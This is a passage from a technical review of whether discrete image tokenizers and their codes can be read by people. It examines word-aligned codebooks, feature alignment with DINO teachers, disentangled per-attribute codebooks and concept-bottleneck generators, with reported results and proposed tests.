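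The distances between codes resemble those between words, but this doesn't show that the codes correspond to what the words refer to. If codes 33 and 232 changed places, so that "wings" went with the chest and "chest" with the wings, their similarity would still be 0.46. Training also minimises the difference between the two sets of distances, so a low score is expected. The pairing applies to only one picture at a time, so code 33 could go with "wings" in one photograph and "beak" in the next. A position's context vector can also resemble "wings" because of information from elsewhere in the picture.

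The network restored a single hidden word correctly 84% of the time for bird captions and over 99% of the time for face captions. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often it could have guessed the word from the rest of the caption alone. The examples include "has" and "is", which a reader could often restore without seeing the picture.

Captions seem to make the codebook more useful. They improved VQGAN's reconstruction FID on the bird pictures from 3.6 to 3.1, and the FID of faces generated without a prompt from 10.2 to 9.1. A model that used the codes to answer questions about photographs was right 41.0% of the time, up from 37.8%. Liang and colleagues write that such results remain far below those of specialised systems. They also acknowledge that their method assumes one code for each word, although a single code might correspond to several words.

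*Towards Improved Text-Aligned Codebook Learning* (2025) replaces short captions with long generated ones, which might mention the background and small objects that short ones omit. Its tokenizer, TA-VQ, aligns its three levels of codes with words, phrases and sentences. But a caption doesn't mark where each thing is in the picture, so a model still has to infer which patch belongs with which word.

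### Does the word fit the patch?

CLIP scores are the main evidence that word-based tokens are readable, but they compare words with the whole picture, not with the patch each token covers. Chan and colleagues' labels have the same weakness, and so does SPAE's training. Its semantic loss rewards "Thermo" equally wherever it appears in the picture, so the loss can't explain why that token was assigned to the thermometer. The encoder's information about each region may be the reason, but one example isn't enough to rule out chance.

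A direct test would use photographs with outlined objects, such as those in SPIN. For every code whose word names an object or part, researchers could count how often its tokens fall inside a matching outline, then shuffle the words among the codes and count again. If tokens labeled "wing" fell on wings no more often than tokens given that label by shuffling, the word would not indicate what its tokens depict. Neither the SPAE paper nor the V2L paper reports such a count, and both show the fit between words and regions only through examples.

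In one test of LG-VQ's codes, a model received a phrase describing something in a photograph and had to locate it by drawing a box around it. The box was close enough to the correct one in 9.6% of cases, compared with 9.1% for VQGAN's codes. Training with captions evidently did little to help this model find what words refer to, though a better model might have extracted more from either set of codes.

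These studies also don't ask people to read the tokens. For global tokens such as V2L's, a researcher could show someone the words for one picture and ask them to pick out that picture from several. For local tokens, the person would have to pick out the right patch. Without such a test, a language model's high accuracy is weak evidence that the tokens are readable, because the model can learn from examples that an odd string of words goes with a class label.

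### Codes that help a language model without being readable

A language model may depend little on what the words mean when it repairs damaged pictures. Zhu and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 to predict a picture's missing or damaged tokens. As examples, they gave it ten copies of the same picture's tokens, each with between 23% and 50% of the tokens replaced at random. The model could therefore predict many of the right tokens from what most of the copies had in common, whatever the words meant. They compared their own local V2L tokens with those of VQGAN, LQAE and SPAE, using 256 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 for each. With the largest version of LLaMA 2, the FID for removing blur was 10.4 with V2L tokens, 14.3 with VQGAN's and 18.1 with SPAE's. SPAE did worse than VQGAN even though its CLIP loss rewards relevant words and VQGAN's training doesn't. On filling a hole in the middle of the picture,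 SPAE did slightly better, at 12.8 compared with VQGAN's 14.1. These scores also depend on how well each decoder rebuilds pictures, so they don't isolate the effect of the words.

*Decoupling Vision and Language* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFT, a method that uses no words in its codebook. CRAFT takes a frozen codebook from VILA-U, a model that both interprets and generates pictures, and retrains only the image encoder. The encoder learns to pick the existing codes that best help a language model answer questions in a specialised field. A second, often smaller, language model supplies the training signal. Any language model trained on the same codebook can then use the new encoder without changes.

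Across ten tests, including plant diseases and medical images, CRAFT improved accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points. The language model evidently gets useful information from codes identified only by number. In one picture, code 11745 covers most of the white background and code 5825 appears on a Chihuahua. A person could name both codes, but Wu and colleagues don't count how often either code appears on the same content in other pictures. Retraining the encoder can also change where a code appears while its number and vector stay the same, so a name that fitted before might no longer fit.

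## Does training tokens on semantic features make them stand for objects?

A designer can also use feature alignment, which trains the tokenizer to match the features of a vision model that already recognises objects, without tying the codes to words. This puts much more information about objects into the tokens, as distillation from HuBERT does for phonemes in speech codecs. But it does little by itself to give each object its own token, and nobody seems to have shown that any code trained this way stands for the same thing in every picture.

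### What feature alignment rewards

The vision model, called the teacher, stays fixed during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepWAM*, use a simple version of the loss for a video tokenizer with continuous tokens:

L = L_rec + λ‖Wz − G(x)‖².

L_rec is the usual reconstruction loss, z is the tokenizer's output, and G(x) is the teacher's features for the image x. The learned matrix W predicts those features from z, and λ weights the second term. A discrete tokenizer can apply the same loss to its code vectors.

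The second term can change which codes give the lower loss. In the earlier example with two codes, the reconstruction error was 0.25 for dark and bright codes and 25 for cat and dog codes. Suppose the teacher outputs 0 for every cat and 10 for every dog, and λ is 2. With dark and bright codes, the best prediction is 5 for every patch, which adds 2 × 25 = 50 to the loss, for a total of 50.25. With cat and dog codes, the second term is 0, so the total stays at 25.

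A squared error on features favours whatever varies most in those features. *DINO-Tok* (2025) sorts the feature channels of the teacher DINOv3 by how much they vary, and finds clear semantic structure in the channels that vary most and increasing noise in those that vary less. The tokens may still inherit distinctions from the teacher that people have no name for.

Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues (2025) trained an early version of their image tokenizer, *FlexTok*, with and without alignment to DINOv2. Alignment barely changed the average pixel error (0.078 to 0.075), but it cut a measure of how different the reconstructions look to people from 0.220 to 0.128. It also lowered the FID of newly generated pictures from 22.2 to 7.4.

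Some tokenizers go further and train the tokens only on the feature loss. *FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate decoder to turn the tokens into pixels, and blocks the decoder's gradients from reaching the tokens. With DINOv3 as the teacher, generation FID was 2.92 with tokens trained on pixels and 1.48 with tokens trained on features. Training on both gave a result in between. The same pattern held for two of the three other teachers. As with SeQ-GAN, better FID scores don't show that the tokens became easier to interpret.

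Matching the teacher's features more closely doesn't always help either. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) reports that the error in reproducing those features does not reliably predict how well a model can interpret images from the tokens, and that the number of bits available mattered more.

### Reading a picture crop by crop

*COMiT* (2026) combines feature alignment with an unusual encoder, modelled on how people describe a scene by attending to one region after another. Its message has 256 tokens, each with one of 64,000 FSQ codes, and starts with the same code in every position. At step k, a transformer f receives a crop cₖ, its offset aₖ from the previous crop and the current message, and computes a new message:

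mₖ = FSQ(f(cₖ, aₖ, mₖ₋₁)).

The model can rewrite any token at any step. During training, it sees between one and nine crops, each 96 pixels wide, from a picture 256 pixels wide. About half the time, the whole picture replaces the first crop. The number of crops is random so that the model can't reserve part of the message for later crops. A version that always saw four crops in training left 37% of the positions almost unused after the first crop, compared with at most 6% in the versions trained with a random number.

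The same transformer then reconstructs the whole picture from the final message. It receives a mixture of the picture x and random noise ε, xₜ = tx + (1 − t)ε, and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. To reconstruct the picture, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction it predicts.

Two alignment losses accompany this reconstruction loss. One, called REPA, compares the transformer's vectors for image patches with DINOv2's vectors for the same patches. The other, SREPA, works on the message. It passes the transformer's vectors for the 256 tokens through a small network, averages the results into one vector f̄ and pulls that towards DINOv2's summary ψ(x) of the whole picture:

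L_SREPA = exp(−cos(ψ(x), f̄)).

### Containing an object and assigning it to a token

The researchers trained versions of the smallest model, COMiT-B, without SREPA or without the crops to find out what each contributes. They measured recognition with a probe, a small transformer trained to sort the messages into the 100 classes of ImageNet-100.

They measured localisation on CSSD, a set of 200 photographs, each with an outline around one prominent object. For every token, they recorded how strongly each part of the picture drew on it during decoding, and kept the top 30% of positions. They scored the match between this area and the outlined object by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. For each photograph, they used only the score of the best-matching token.

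| Version of COMiT-B | ImageNet-100 accuracy | CSSD localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 82.91% | 0.527 |
| Without SREPA | 72.26% | 0.507 |
| Without crops in training | 80.94% | 0.338 |

SREPA raises accuracy by 10.65 points but the localisation score by only 0.020, while the crops raise accuracy by 1.97 points and the localisation score by 0.189. All three versions encoded each test picture in a single step, so the differences come from training.

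A message can therefore encode that a picture shows a dog without assigning the dog to any particular token. The version trained without crops comes close to this, with high accuracy and poor localisation. The lack of a single dog token hardly matters for classification, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to remove the dog by changing one token.

The SREPA loss has so little effect on localisation because it is computed from the average of a message's token vectors. Suppose a message has two tokens, with vectors (2, 0) for a dog and (0, 2) for a bicycle, so their average is (1, 1). If both tokens instead mix the two objects and have the vector (1, 1), the average and the loss are the same. Crops may encourage the model to separate the objects. When a crop shows only the bicycle, the model has to add the bicycle to the message without damaging what it has stored about the dog,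 which is easier if the two are in different tokens.

Picking the best of 256 tokens with the help of the true outline raises the localisation score even for tokens unrelated to objects, so the comparison between versions means more than the absolute values. The effect of SREPA on localisation is also smaller than the difference between two full models. Another copy of COMiT-B, trained from a different random start and with gradients passed back through more crops, scored 0.566. The version without SREPA kept REPA, so the experiment doesn't show that crops would work without any feature alignment.

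A harder test used 230 large objects in COCO photographs, most of which show several things. An object counted as located if some token's area matched it with a score above 0.5. COMiT-B located 25.7% of the objects, compared with 23.5% without SREPA, a difference well within the margin of error. Without crops it located 17.4%. The larger COMiT-L located 36.5%, so nearly two thirds of the objects still had no token that matched them well.

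Both tests assess individual tokens, not whether a code keeps the same meaning across images. The attention for a code's token could fall on a dog in one photograph and a lamp in the next, and both would count as successes. Attention also shows only where the decoder uses a token, not whether the token controls what appears there.

### Unseen pairs and relations

If a tokenizer stores objects separately, a probe that has learned to recognise dogs and bicycles when each is paired with other objects should also recognise them together. *COMiT* tests this with COCO photographs that contain exactly two kinds of object. The probe trains on some pairs and is tested on new pairings of the same kinds. It succeeds if both kinds are among its top five guesses out of 90.

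A second test uses Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled relations such as "man riding horse". The probe must pick the correct relation for a picture from a set that includes relations from other pictures. The table shows the results of both tests, including the share of large objects located in the COCO test. The FlexTok version in the table has 860 million parameters, slightly fewer than COMiT-XL.

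| Tokenizer | Large objects located | Unseen pairs named | Relations identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexTok | 21.7% | 38.6% | 54.5% |
| COMiT-B | 25.7% | 41.5% | 52.1% |
| COMiT-L | 36.5% | 45.3% | 56.4% |
| COMiT-XL | 34.8% | 39.5% | 55.6% |

COMiT-L does best on all three tests, and all four models are far ahead of TiTok, whose three versions named between 6% and 13% of the unseen pairs. But models that locate objects better don't always do better on unseen pairs or relations. COMiT-XL located many more objects than FlexTok but was less than a percentage point ahead on unseen pairs. COMiT-B also located more objects than FlexTok but did worse on relations. The ablations don't cover unseen pairs or relations, so it is unclear how much of COMiT-L's lead comes from giving objects their own tokens.

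The relation test is also easier than it sounds. If the alternatives to "man riding horse" come from pictures of cups and tables, recognising a horse is enough to pick the right answer. Offering "horse riding man" as an alternative would test whether the tokens record the relation itself.

### Tokens ordered from coarse to fine

The tokenizers FlexTok and Semanticist encode the gist of a picture in the first few tokens and add detail in later ones.

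FlexTok turns a picture into a sequence of 256 tokens from 64,000 FSQ codes. During training, it keeps a random number of tokens from the start of the sequence, hides the rest and reconstructs the picture from what remains. If every length from 1 to 256 is equally likely, the token in position i survives with probability

(257 − i)/256.

The first token is always present and is sometimes the only one, while the last is present in only one case in 256. The encoder therefore does best when it puts the information that is most useful by itself first. FlexTok's decoder, like COMiT's, generates an image from noise, so it can produce a sharp image from even one token by inventing everything the token doesn't specify.

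Bachmann and colleagues decoded token sequences of increasing length to see what the early tokens convey. In their example pictures, the first tokens were enough to produce a grey bird, a mountain scene or people in colourful clothes, but reproducing each person's position and clothing took many more. Newly generated pictures showed the same pattern. For the prompt "a corgi's head depicted as an explosion of a nebula", two tokens produced an artistic picture of a dog, and later tokens added the breed and the nebula.

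A viewer can't tell from a single decoded picture which parts came from the tokens and which the decoder added, so Bachmann and colleagues also decoded the same tokens from ten different random starts. Anything all ten pictures share must come from the tokens or from the decoder's general tendencies. For "a red apple", the pictures quickly became alike as the number of tokens grew, and 4 to 16 tokens were enough to match the prompt. A detailed prompt about graffiti of a rocket ship needed all 256.

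Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images*, built Semanticist on the same principle. The title refers to principal component analysis, which describes data by a series of directions, each accounting for less of the variation than the one before. They prove that, under idealised training, each token's contribution is uncorrelated with the others and explains no more of the variation than the previous token's does. The proof concerns how much a token helps to remove noise from the picture, and doesn't imply that a person could name what the token contributes.

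Wen and colleagues also compared pictures reconstructed from just two tokens with versions made by having one model caption the original and another turn the caption into a picture. Participants saw both versions very briefly and chose the one closer to the original. The two-token version scored close to 0.5, the score for no preference. Wen and colleagues conclude that the tokens capture the overall content about as well as language does. But the score would also be 0.5 if participants saw the versions too briefly to tell them apart.

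Feature alignment also affects this order. Semanticist reconstructed images about equally well with and without alignment to DINOv2 when it used all the tokens, but the aligned version was much better when only the first few were used.

Semanticist uses continuous tokens, so it has no codes whose meaning could be stable or unstable. Wen and colleagues chose continuous tokens because a steady decline in importance from token to token is hard to achieve with quantised ones. *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) instead uses discrete codes, on the grounds that they separate meanings more clearly.

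FlexTok does have codes, and those in the first position are the most likely to have a fixed meaning. When the decoder receives only one token, no other token can alter its effect, so each of the 64,000 codes corresponds to a fixed range of pictures. Someone could decode each code many times and ask people what the pictures have in common. The answer probably wouldn't be a simple category. There are 64 codes for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, yet when FlexTok's prior generated pictures of a given class, a classifier's accuracy kept rising with the number of tokens until about 32, so the first code doesn't simply identify the class. Codes in later positions are less likely to have a fixed meaning because they refine what the earlier ones established, as later codes do in RVQ.

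### Erasing tokens one at a time

*Structure over Pixels* (Wyrwiński, Dobek and Krawiec, 2026) reports the most direct interpretability tests of a recent aligned tokenizer. The tokenizer, STROP, learns only to reproduce DINOv3's features. It has 1,024 codes and adjusts the number of tokens to each image, using about 24 on average. On simple computer-generated scenes, the number of tokens rose with the number of objects (a correlation of 0.74).

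To find out what token k does, the researchers removed it and measured how much the reconstructed features changed at each place s:

Δₖ(s) = 1 − cos(Z(s), Z₋ₖ(s)),

where Z is the result with all tokens and Z₋ₖ the result without token k. In their examples, removing a token changed one area of the picture. Grouping places by which tokens affected them gave regions similar to those found by grouping DINOv3's own features.

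This is an intervention, so it shows control more directly than COMiT's attention maps do. But a local effect doesn't show that a token stands for an object, because removing a token from an ordinary grid also changes mainly one area. A version trained with a 5 by 5 grid of tokens did about as well as STROP at labelling the regions of a picture. The test also measures changes in DINOv3's features rather than in a visible picture.

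In another test, Wyrwiński and colleagues linked each place in a picture to the token whose removal affected it most. They gave each code the most common label among the places linked to its tokens in 256 photographs. They then applied these labels unchanged to another 256, which is the right way to check whether a code's meaning carries over to new pictures. They describe the result as a many-to-one mapping from codes to 27 categories of object and background. But with 1,024 codes and one label for each, many codes will share a label whatever they mean. The labels also rest on little evidence, since 256 photographs with about 24 tokens each provide only about six uses per code.

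### What a probe can read and a person can't

Probes work very well on STROP's tokens. A small transformer that read only the tokens scored 39.3 at marking out the 27 categories, compared with 46.2 for a probe on DINOv3's original features. FlexTok's tokens scored 32.7 with about the same number of bits. But Wyrwiński and colleagues call the readability of the raw sequence their most visible limitation. A language model given the tokens could recover the rough layout of a scene but could not reliably match attributes to objects.

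A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples and can combine tokens in ways a reader would never notice. Suppose a picture has two tokens, each of which is code 1 or code 2, and it shows a dog exactly when the two differ. A small network can learn this rule and detect every dog. But if the four combinations are equally common, half the pictures with code 1 in a given position show a dog, and the same is true of code 2, so someone looking through the uses of either code would find no concept to name.

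Probe scores also depend on the probe's design. *COMiT* reports 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet-100 for COMiT-B and 80.3% for the smallest FlexTok with a probe that could relate tokens to each other. FlexTok scored slightly higher, at 72.1% to COMiT-B's 71.7%, with a simpler probe that gave each position its own fixed weights. FlexTok suits the simpler probe because its tokens have fixed roles, with the most important information first.

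The effect of adding tokens on probe accuracy varies. Semanticist's accuracy peaked with a small number of tokens and then fell, which Wen and colleagues attribute to details obscuring the category. FlexTok's kept rising, reaching 64.6% on the full ImageNet. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a probe with separate weights for each token can give no weight to tokens that don't help. A fall in accuracy may therefore reflect how a probe combines and learns from the tokens more than what they contain.

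In the COMiT experiments, averaging the tokens' numbers over all positions before applying the simpler probe reduced accuracy to 6.4% (guessing would give 1%). The drop could mean that a code's meaning depends on its position, but it could also come from the averaging itself, which reduces the whole message to six numbers and hides which codes it contained. A probe given only the count of each code could distinguish between these explanations.

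## Can one code per attribute, and a prior over such codes, make generation readable?

A token is easier to name if it records only one attribute, such as an object's colour, so some tokenizers give each attribute its own codebook. This often works without labels in simple computer-generated scenes, where changing one code can recolour one object without changing the rest. It works much less well on pictures of a real robot arm. On ordinary photographs, generators with readable attributes rely on names that people supply, and they still need an unnamed channel for whatever those names leave out.

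### A small codebook for each number

Hsu and colleagues call their tokenizer QLAE (quantised-latent autoencoder). Its encoder f describes an image x with a short list of numbers, called latents. Each latent has its own codebook Vⱼ of ten learned values, and the quantiser replaces the latent with the nearest of them:

zⱼ = argmin |f(x)ⱼ − v|, over all values v in Vⱼ.

Suppose there are two latents, each with its own codebook of the values −0.5, 0 and 0.5. An encoder output of (0.4, −0.1) becomes (0.5, 0), one of nine possible codes. If training moves 0.5 in the first codebook to 0.6, all three codes that use it move together. In an ordinary VQ codebook of nine vectors, each vector can move without the others. FSQ has a similar grid, but its values are fixed.

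The grid makes it easy for the decoder to treat 0.5 as red wherever it occurs, but the decoder could still treat it as red for cubes and blue for balls. To discourage this, Hsu and colleagues use unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks the networks' weights towards zero during training and so favours simple rules. They conjecture that the simplest mapping from the grid to the images is close to the one that produced the images. The method needs some such assumption because, as Locatello and colleagues proved, the data alone can't identify the right attributes.

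### Modularity, explicitness and compactness

Hsu and colleagues also defined three scores for datasets with known attributes. The modularity and compactness scores are based on normalised mutual information (NMI), which is PNMI with an attribute replacing the phoneme and a latent replacing the code.

Modularity measures whether each latent concerns only one attribute. For each latent, the calculation divides its largest NMI by the sum of its NMIs with all n attributes. If A is the average of this ratio over the latents, then

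modularity = (A − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

With two attributes, a latent that removes 60% of the uncertainty about colour and 20% of that about shape has a ratio of 0.75 and a score of 0.5. Compactness swaps the roles of latents and attributes, and measures whether each attribute is confined to one latent. Explicitness measures how well a linear model can predict each attribute from all the latents. It ranges from 0, when the latents don't improve the prediction, to 1, when the prediction is perfect.

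The table gives average modularity on four datasets. Shapes3D shows a single object in a plain room, Isaac3D shows a rendered robot arm, Falcor3D shows one rendered scene under changing light and camera positions, and MPI3D shows a real robot arm. β-TCVAE is a continuous method that penalises dependence between latents.

| Method | Shapes3D | Isaac3D | Falcor3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
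| VQ-VAE | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

One QLAE model reached a modularity of 0.99 on Shapes3D, but its compactness was only 0.53, compared with 0.62 for β-TCVAE. Some loss of compactness is unavoidable because Hsu and colleagues used twice as many latents as attributes. If all twelve latents were active on Shapes3D and each attribute were split evenly between two of them, compactness would be 0.45. When compactness is low, a user may have to change two numbers to set the floor colour.

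Removing weight decay lowered QLAE's average modularity over the four datasets from 0.76 to 0.63, and giving all the latents the same codebook lowered it to 0.68. Sharing the codebook made almost no difference on Shapes3D, however.

High modularity doesn't guarantee that a latent's values are readable. A latent that removes 1% of the uncertainty about colour, and none about anything else, counts as perfectly modular. A latent can also encode only colour but use one value for both red and orange. On MPI3D, the arm's horizontal position has 40 settings and each codebook has ten values, so a single codebook can't give each position its own value.

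QLAE trains without labels, but labels probably influenced which models Hsu and colleagues reported. They tuned the weight decay for each dataset and kept the best-performing setting, and computing the scores requires labels. They judged the latents themselves, without outside participants, by varying each one in turn and looking at the decoded pictures. In their Isaac3D examples, a latent usually changed one attribute and sometimes two. They write that they don't fully understand why the method works so well, and that it may suit these benchmarks because the attributes, like QLAE's latents, are discrete.

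### One shared codebook and a penalty for dependence

A fixed number of values per latent can be too many for an attribute with few options and too few for one with many. For this reason Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, let all the latents share one codebook of 64 values. To keep the attributes apart, their FactorQVAE adds a penalty on the total correlation,

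TC = KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ),

which is zero when the latents are independent and grows as they come to predict one another. A discriminator estimates it by learning to tell the latents of real images from lists in which each latent comes from a randomly chosen image.

On Shapes3D, the penalty raised modularity from 0.69 to 0.84. QLAE scored 0.71 in tests by Baykal and colleagues, who used a different network and 16 values per latent, but its developers had reported 0.95. Its success therefore seems to depend heavily on such choices. The ranking also depends on how modularity is measured. On an older measure, based on how much a predictor relies on each latent, QLAE led by 0.91 to 0.86.

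Different attributes seem to use different parts of the shared codebook. In the three latents that Baykal and colleagues examined on Isaac3D, lighting direction used more codes than wall colour, which has fewer options, and the two attributes used mostly different codes. A code's number therefore gives some indication of which attribute it describes.

But a code's effect still depends on the rest of the picture. When the researchers varied the latents for floor colour in one Shapes3D picture, orange never appeared, although the dataset includes orange floors. When they swapped latents between pictures, one pair exchanged attributes exactly, but in another the floor colours came out wrong. Two latents represented floor colour, and sometimes only one of them had any effect.

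On MPI3D, FactorQVAE had a modularity of 0.33 and QLAE 0.31. Baykal and colleagues suggest that real environments are hard because their attributes depend on one another and some are continuous. Dependence can't explain the difficulty on MPI3D, which has exactly one picture for each combination of attributes, so no attribute predicts another. The finely graded arm positions may be part of the problem.

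Dependence would matter in everyday photographs, though. If most yellow fruit in a collection are bananas, a tokenizer with one latent for colour and another for type of fruit has dependent latents, so the penalty discourages the representation that a person would find readable.

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) combines quantisation and independence with a third constraint, which limits how much one latent can alter the effect of another. This third constraint addresses the kind of failure seen with the orange floor. Adding the three together brought little benefit, but a modified version gave the best results on four image benchmarks, and removing any of the three made the results worse.

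### Naming the change instead of the code

Another option is to leave the codes unreadable and learn what a named change does to them. In *Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions*, Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023) freeze a grid tokenizer that has several codebooks and train a second network on pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled attribute. Given the first picture's codes and an action, such as "next object colour", the network predicts the second picture's codes. It also learns a graph of which old codes each new code depends on, and a mask of the places the action affects.

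In the Shapes3D examples, each action changes the intended attribute and almost nothing else, even when the camera moves and most of the pixels change. Changing an object's shape also alters the background around it slightly, and this error can build up over repeated edits.

Given two pictures, the system can also infer the action that turns one into the other. It identified the changed attribute in 90% of pairs from Shapes3D but only 58% from DSprites, a set of small flat shapes. It reached 94% on Cars3D, but the numbers of variations in that dataset's three attributes are in a ratio of roughly 1 to 6 to 30. If the test pairs follow the same ratio, always guessing the most common attribute would be right about 81% of the time.

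A user of this system chooses a readable action, but one action may change codes across the whole grid, so the readable actions don't give any individual code a meaning. The system also needs more supervision than QLAE, because someone has to list the possible actions in advance and supply pairs of images that differ in only one respect. Such pairs are easy to produce by rendering but hard to obtain from photographs.

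### Separate codes for each object's attributes

One colour latent isn't enough for a scene with a teal ball and a grey cylinder. *Neural Language of Thought Models* (Wu, Lee and Ahn, 2024) first divides the scene into objects, then gives each object's attributes separate codes. The model's name, NLoTM, refers to the hypothesis that human thought uses a language-like system of mental symbols.

The division relies on slot attention, in which a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete for the features at each place in the image. The slots' shares at each place add up to one, so a slot that takes most of the ball's features leaves little of them for the others. NLoTM then cuts each slot into equal blocks and replaces every block with the nearest vector in that block's codebook.

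All the slots use the same set of codebooks, so the code for teal can be the same for a ball and a cylinder. With one code per attribute, five colours and five shapes need ten codes, whereas a codebook of whole objects would need 25. When Wu and colleagues tried one code per object, the model couldn't reconstruct even simple scenes.

Training uses no attribute labels, so a person has to find out what each block does. Wu and colleagues encoded a scene from CLEVR-Easy, a set of computer-made pictures of coloured solids, then replaced one code at a time and decoded the result. Replacing one block's code changed only the colour of the chosen object, apart from a few errors such as a cylinder that vanished. Replacing another's moved the object and changed its size. The size change may just be perspective, since objects in this dataset differ only in shape, colour and position, and nearer ones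 look larger.

The researchers also encoded 1,000 pictures and looked up which objects used particular codes. Three codes from the colour block were used for grey, purple and teal objects, and swapping them into the test scene produced those colours. This is unusually good evidence for a code's meaning, because it covers both where the code occurs and what it controls. However, the researchers selected these three codes, and they report no purity for the codebooks, even though the attributes of every object in a computer-made scene are known.

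Many codes are probably synonyms, because each block has 64 codes and CLEVR-Easy has only eight colours. A further test also suggests this. A classifier had to find the odd one out among four objects, using shapes and colours absent from its own training. It was right 99% of the time when given the codebook vectors but only 47% when given the code numbers. Wu and colleagues explain that the numbers don't show when two codes both mean blue.

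### Sampling a scene attribute by attribute

NLoTM's prior is a transformer that learns which attributes and objects occur together. Like VQGAN's prior, it predicts each code from all the earlier ones. A CLEVR-Easy scene has four slots with eight blocks each, so generating it takes 32 steps. The prior samples all eight codes of one slot before moving to the next. Every eighth step therefore samples the code for the same block, such as colour, in a new slot, whereas FlexTok's sequences run from coarse to fine.

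In principle, a user could check the prior's probabilities for the 64 codes before the second object's colour is sampled, and see which colours are likely next to a teal ball. The user could then replace the sampled code, and the later objects would depend on the new colour. Replacing the same code after sampling has finished should change only that object. Wu and colleagues tested replacements in an encoded scene but did not intervene during sampling.

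Only the plan of the scene, given by the 32 codes, is readable. A second transformer turns these codes into the tokens of an ordinary grid tokenizer, which still have no names, and the tokenizer turns those tokens into pixels. AudioLM similarly adds acoustic tokens to a semantic outline.

The researchers tested whether the prior learns rules about attributes, using scenes of flat shapes in which exactly one object has a property no other object shares. They inspected 128 generated pictures per model by hand, and the table shows how many obeyed this rule. The dVAE is a grid tokenizer with a transformer prior.

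| Scenes | VQ-VAE | dVAE | NLoTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 29% | 76% | 75% |
| Four objects | 22% | 62% | 66% |
| Four objects, textured background | 20% | 30% | 42% |

With so few pictures, chance could easily explain the differences between NLoTM and the dVAE in the first two rows, and the difference in the last row is only borderline significant. Separate codes for attributes therefore don't clearly help the prior follow the rule, except perhaps against a complicated background. The inspection covered only the finished pictures, so it doesn't show that people can read the codes.

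The method is sensitive to its settings. With three objects, accuracy fell from 75% to 33% when the codebooks grew from 64 codes to 256, and to 55% when the number of blocks rose from eight to 16. Someone applying the method to new pictures wouldn't know the right settings in advance.

Wu and colleagues' most realistic test used scenes built from 3D scans of shoes, bottles, cans and cups. A small version of the model smoothed away the details, and a larger one improved the FID from 114 to 73. They did not report what the codes stood for in these scenes. They write that the method has worked well only on synthetic data, and that forcing position and pose into discrete codes is also a limitation.

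### Named concepts inside a generator

Photographs become more manageable if people choose the concepts beforehand. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, insert a layer of named concepts into a generator and train it on labelled pictures. For a concept such as "smiling", the layer computes a vector w⁺ for its presence, a vector w⁻ for its absence and a probability c that it is present. It passes on the mixture

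w = c w⁺ + (1 − c) w⁻.

A user steers the picture by setting c to 1 or 0. These vectors are continuous and the layer has no codebook, so the readable part is the probability.

No list of concepts covers everything in a photograph, so the layer also passes on an unnamed vector. Training minimises

L = L_task + α L_concept + β L_orth.

L_task is the generator's usual loss, and L_concept penalises wrong concept probabilities. L_orth penalises cosine similarity between the unnamed vector and the concept vectors, to stop the unnamed one from duplicating the concepts. This is only a partial safeguard, because a concept vector (a, 0) and an unnamed vector (0, a) have zero similarity although both contain a. The later layers could then use a from the unnamed vector instead of the user's setting. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge such leakage as a limitation.

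They measured steering with classifiers that were at least 98% accurate on real photographs. They generated pictures in which the classifier did not find a concept, switched that concept on, and counted how often the classifier then found it. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, for bird and face photographs with those of a standard conditioning method for each type of generator.

| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
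|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN (ACGAN) | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| GAN with concept layer | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Standard diffusion (classifier-free guidance) | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion with concept layer | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |

The concept layer holds up much better than the standard GAN as the list of concepts grows, but about three quarters of attempts still fail in the best case. The measure also doesn't account for side effects, so switching on "smiling" counts as a success even if the face becomes another person's.

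The layer hardly affects picture quality, as the StyleGAN2 generator has an FID of 9.1 with it and 9.0 without it. The named concepts alone are far from enough to produce a good picture, since removing the unnamed vector from the GAN raised the FID to 44.1 and cut the success rate on eight face concepts from 25.6% to 16.5%.

Ismail and colleagues also use the probabilities to explain pictures, treating the most probable concepts as the most important. But as with a probe, a high probability for "smiling" shows only that the layer detects a smile, not how much the generator relies on it.

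Labelling every training picture is expensive, and newer work tries to avoid it. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds concepts to an already trained generator and replaces hand-made labels with automatic ones. Crowd workers also judged whether they could see the concepts in the pictures, a check that the other methods lack. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), CLIP supplies labels for any list of concepts a user writes, and the resulting layer can steer both an image generator and a model that answers in text. Its concepts can only be as reliable as CLIP's recognition of them. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) raises the same objection to automatic labels in general.

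The protein model is also the closest of these systems to a readable prior over discrete tokens. It has a concept layer inside a language model, so a user can set a property for the whole protein while the model still chooses every token. However, its tokens stand for amino acids, which already have names. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) extends the approach to molecules. A prior over learned image, video or audio codes could also contain a concept layer, but there seems to be no published example. Such a layer would let a user read and set "dog" or "night", but the codes that produce the dog would be no easier to name.

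## What changes in the output when a token is edited?

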